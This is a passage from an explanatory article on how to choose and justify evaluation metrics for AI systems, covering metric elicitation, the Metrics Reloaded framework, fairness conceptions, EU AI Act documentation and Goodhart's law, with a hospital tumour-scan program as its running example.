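| 2 | 0%, 12.5%, 25%, 37.5%, 50% | 25% | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| 3 | 12.5%, 18.75%, 25%, 31.25%, 37.5% | 18.75% | 12.5% to 25% |

After two more rounds, the doctor has answered 20 questions and the range runs from 18.75% to about 21.9%. The midpoint, 20.3%, implies that a missed tumour is 3.9 times as bad as a false alarm.

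Hiranandani and colleagues proved that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. With simulated users, the algorithm recovered weights like these almost exactly. It did less well with metrics that are fractions, such as F1. On one real dataset, a simulated user gave true positives and true negatives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the numerator, and the algorithm returned 0.23 and 0.77. The two metrics still gave roughly proportional scores to the classifiers tested, so they might lead to similar choices, but the recovered weights are not a reliable guide to what the user values.

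Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran the first test of metric elicitation with real people. Ten subjects compared classifiers for diagnosing breast cancer. Their choices implied that a missed cancer was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm. Each subject then chose a classifier from each of 15 more random pairs. The elicited metrics predicted 91% of these choices on average, and 73% in the worst case.

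Ali and colleagues point out that they had no baseline for comparison. Some of the random pairs were probably easy, and one set of weights for all ten people might have done almost as well. Half the subjects had no knowledge of healthcare and only two reported any, so the study also provides little evidence of how doctors would respond.

The search was also too coarse for people who care a great deal about missed cancers, because it stopped once the range for a was narrower than 0.05. For the two subjects with the most extreme weights, the final range was about 0.016 to 0.047, so a missed cancer could be anywhere from 20 to 63 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital with similar views would need a few more rounds to narrow the range.

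The interviews were encouraging. The subjects found it easier to compare two classifiers than to say how much worse one error was than the other, which none of them could do with full confidence. They also asked for recall alongside the raw counts, and for a description of what each error would mean for a patient. More recent work, such as *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025), looks at trade-offs beyond accuracy, which for the tumour program might include its price.

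### Metrics Reloaded

Many teams will not run their own elicitation study. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) offers recommendations for those working in biomedical image analysis. A consortium of 73 experts developed them between 2020 and 2022 through five workshops and nine surveys, using a Delphi process, in which experts comment on successive drafts until enough of them agree.

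Users first answer questions about the type of task, what they care about, the size and shape of the structures in the images, the data, and the program's output. Their answers form a "problem fingerprint", which decision trees use to select suitable metrics. For example, someone planning radiotherapy needs the exact outline of a tumour, while someone tracking cells may only need to know where each cell's centre is. They should use different metrics, even though the same neural network could do both jobs.

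The type of task matters most when structures vary in size. Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 1,000 pixels and another of 10, and a program outlines the large one perfectly but misses the small one. The Dice score, which is F1 over pixels, is 0.995, but recall is 50% if we count tumours instead of pixels. Metrics Reloaded has users specify early on whether they need to detect separate objects, so that they don't choose Dice alone for a task like this.

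The hospital's program labels whole scans, and its two kinds of error are not equally bad. For such cases the framework generally recommends expected cost and a metric that covers all thresholds, usually AUC. It also suggests calibration metrics for users who need trustworthy probabilities. Luciana Ferrer and Ben Van Calster, who argue for expected cost and net benefit in their papers, both belonged to the consortium, so its recommendations are not independent support for those metrics.

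More than 75% of the experts had to approve each of the framework's ten components. In the final round, at most 7% disagreed with any of them. But Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no method exists for measuring whether one set of metrics is better than another, so they relied on consensus, feedback from other researchers and worked examples. This evidence shows that specialists find the advice sensible, but not that hospitals that follow it end up with better programs. The consortium's members came from fields such as medicine, statistics and machine learning, and the paper doesn't list patients among them.

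The final version appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2024. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) reports that researchers can now use an online tool, shortcuts for 21 common problems, and standard implementations of the metrics in MONAI, a software library for medical imaging. The developers are also extending the framework to surgery and image reconstruction.

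Imaging competitions show why such help is needed. Between 2018 and 2022, the organizers of more than half of them gave no reason for their choice of metric, and those of another quarter said the metric was common. Three competitions based their rankings on two metrics that were identical except in name. Reinke and colleagues report that the framework has reached many people through summer schools and professional societies, but they don't say how many teams have changed their metrics.

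### Justifying a metric by argument

Some disagreements about metrics are about what a word means. For contested concepts such as fairness, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, propose first choosing a conception, a specific interpretation of the concept, by asking what purpose the concept serves in the given setting. They then propose deriving a metric from that conception.

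Suppose an insurer has two equally large groups of customers, one with expected claims of $400 per person a year and the other with $800. If fairness means that everyone shares all risks, both groups should pay $600, which is how many people think about health insurance. If it means sharing only bad luck among people with similar risks, the first group should pay $400 and the second $800, as is usual for car insurance. The second scheme would fail a metric that compares the groups' average premiums. The appropriate metric for it compares the expected claims of people who pay the same premium.

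Their other example is a bank that uses AI to approve loans. The philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Simulations suggest that loans people can't repay do the most harm, so Buijsman and Veluwenkamp favour comparing how often each group receives such loans. But a bank could equalise rates of 5% and 10% by raising the first to 10%, which would help nobody. They recognise that Rawls cares about how well off the worst-off are, and suggest measuring that group's financial position directly if the comparison of rates doesn't reflect it.

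This is a method of argument, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp have not tested whether it leads to better metrics. It also doesn't settle the hardest choice, which conception to adopt, because someone who rejects Rawls will reject the metric too. They expect such debates to remain difficult, and advise evaluators to at least state which conception they have adopted and why.

A good argument can still rest on a wrong idea of how people use a system. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose interviewing stakeholders and studying their work before choosing a metric. The result is a "Context Brief" that links people's concerns to constructs and possible indicators. It also separates questions answerable from a model's outputs from those that require observing people at work.

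They illustrate this with an imagined rail company that uses AI to rank job applicants. Managers want to know whether the tool saves time or creates rework, so the construct to measure is productivity. One measure could be, for instance, the hours staff spend rechecking each shortlist. Reviewers under time pressure might also read only the highest-ranked applications, which the model's accuracy on old applications would not reveal.

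*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes FRAME, a larger project based at Virginia State University. FRAME is developing a "testing sandbox", in which large panels of people will use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks, and a "metrics hub", which will turn the observations into indicators. To show what benchmarks miss, the paper cites a field study in which workers who used generative AI took on more tasks and found their work more intense and fragmented. Both papers are proposals, and they share an author, Reva Schwartz. FRAME's approach will be easier to judge once the project shows that its indicators predict something benchmark scores don't.

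### What the EU AI Act requires

According to McCormack and Bendechache's summary of EU law, developers of high-risk AI systems will have to explain in writing why their performance metrics are appropriate. The documentation must also state how accurate the system is for specific people or groups, and cover foreseeable risks and unintended outcomes. For the tumour program, the developer would have to write this documentation, not the hospital.

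The AI Act doesn't prescribe particular metrics. A developer could write that accuracy is appropriate because other developers use it, and it isn't yet clear whether regulators would accept that reason.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, these duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, such as hiring software, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers will need to check the current law for the date that applies to them.

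### When people disagree

Stakeholders often give several answers when asked what they value, but the differences don't always matter. The ovarian cancer model, for instance, was worth using at every threshold that clinicians considered reasonable.

Sometimes it does matter, such as when the hospital is choosing between its original program and the one that finds 48 tumours with 150 false alarms. The second program finds eight more tumours but causes 110 more false alarms, so it is better only for people who think a missed tumour is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm. If ten members of staff had the same views as Ali and colleagues' ten subjects, two would choose the second program and eight would keep the original.

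The result of averaging their views depends on what is averaged. The average of the ten weights implies that a missed tumour is 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm, but converting each person's weight to a ratio and then averaging the ratios gives 10.6. If two programs break even at a ratio of 8, these averages lead to opposite choices. Showing who would choose which program is more informative, and whoever is responsible for the decision can then explain it to those who disagree.

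An average can also hide the views of small groups. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, asked 837 Americans to choose 20 times between two imaginary models that predicted which job applicants an employer would hire. They used these choices to estimate how much each person cared about seven metrics, three of them about fairness, and then sorted people into five clusters. The two largest clusters together contained 89% of participants and had opposite views on precision and specificity, but neither showed particular interest in fairness. Only the three small clusters, of 41, 29 and 22 people, had clear views on the fairness metrics, and those views differed from cluster to cluster.

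Averaging the views of all 837 people would largely cancel out those of the two big clusters and hide those of the small ones. Yokota and Nakao therefore recommend recruiting diverse participants and checking who holds minority views.

However, their clusters should be interpreted cautiously. Twenty choices are few for estimating seven overlapping preferences, so some of the differences may be noise. The participants were also unusual, since 95% said they had experience developing machine learning models. And a minority opinion isn't the same as the opinion of a demographic minority. Of the 92 non-white participants, 77 were in the two large clusters.

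An organisation that wants to protect a small group can set a minimum standard for that group instead of averaging the group's views with everyone else's. The hospital might reject any program whose recall falls below 75% for patients with darker skin or for those under 40. It would need enough tumours from each group to measure this, which may mean collecting extra scans.

People may also change their minds, or answer differently when the question changes. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) looked for sets of weights that fitted the choices of 80 people who had compared AI outputs, and found them for 78. Each of the other two made choices that contradicted each other under the paper's assumptions. This is weak evidence that preferences are stable, because the method used only 180 choices, an average of just over two per person and never more than four, so contradictions had little chance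 to appear.

The paper's method suggests a way to deal with uncertain preferences. It keeps every set of weights that fits a person's choices, instead of picking one. If a program is better under all of them, the hospital can go ahead. If not, the hospital can ask more questions and repeat some old ones a few months later to see whether the answers have changed. Dyrland and colleagues' simulation suggested that small errors in the weights are often harmless.

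### After deployment

A metric that worked well in testing can stop working when people start to depend on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that monetary measures that had tracked inflation stopped doing so once central banks targeted them. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

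*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes what happened when England set waiting-time targets for emergency departments in the 2000s. Some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff for the emergency room. Others made patients wait in ambulances outside, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they were seen that quickly.

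Thomas and Uminsky also cite a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant of how targets go wrong, which fits the tumour program well:

- Regressional: the hospital picks the best of 20 similar programs, and the winner's score is partly luck.
- Extremal: flagging somewhat more scans finds more tumours, but a program that pushes recall to 100% by flagging everything is useless.
- Causal: patients with long reports tend to have more serious illnesses, but making reports longer doesn't help anyone find tumours.
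- Adversarial: a developer who knows the test scans tunes the program to them.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, combining them with people's own accounts, and involving those the system affects. Several metrics are harder to game than one, unless they share a weakness, as recall, F1 and accuracy did with the marked scans. The hospital can also keep some test scans and measures secret from developers. It still has to choose a single program, so it must weigh the measures against each other.

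Stakeholders can approve a metric that doesn't predict the outcomes they care about, so the hospital also has to check what happens to patients. The test suggested that the program would miss 10 tumours among the 920 scans it cleared, or about 11 per thousand. After deployment, radiologists could read a random sample of 1,000 cleared scans, which would take 50 hours at three minutes each. Radiologists may overlook the same faint tumours as the program, so the hospital should also record cancers that doctors diagnose later.

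These checks show whether the program performs as expected. To find out whether the metric is a good way to choose between programs, the hospital would need to compare at least two, preferably by assigning scans to them at random. Each program might get 10,000 scans containing 500 tumours. If one finds 80% of the tumours and the other 85%, the difference is 25 tumours, with a standard error of about 12. A difference in deaths would be much harder to detect. Several hospitals could pool their results, which would also show whether the metric works outside the hospital that chose it.

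The follow-up can repeat the mistake of the software that predicted costs. If the hospital learns of missed cancers only when patients come back, it will undercount them among patients who can't easily see a doctor, and the program will appear to work best for those patients. To avoid this, the hospital would have to contact a random sample of patients whose scans the program cleared, including those who never returned.
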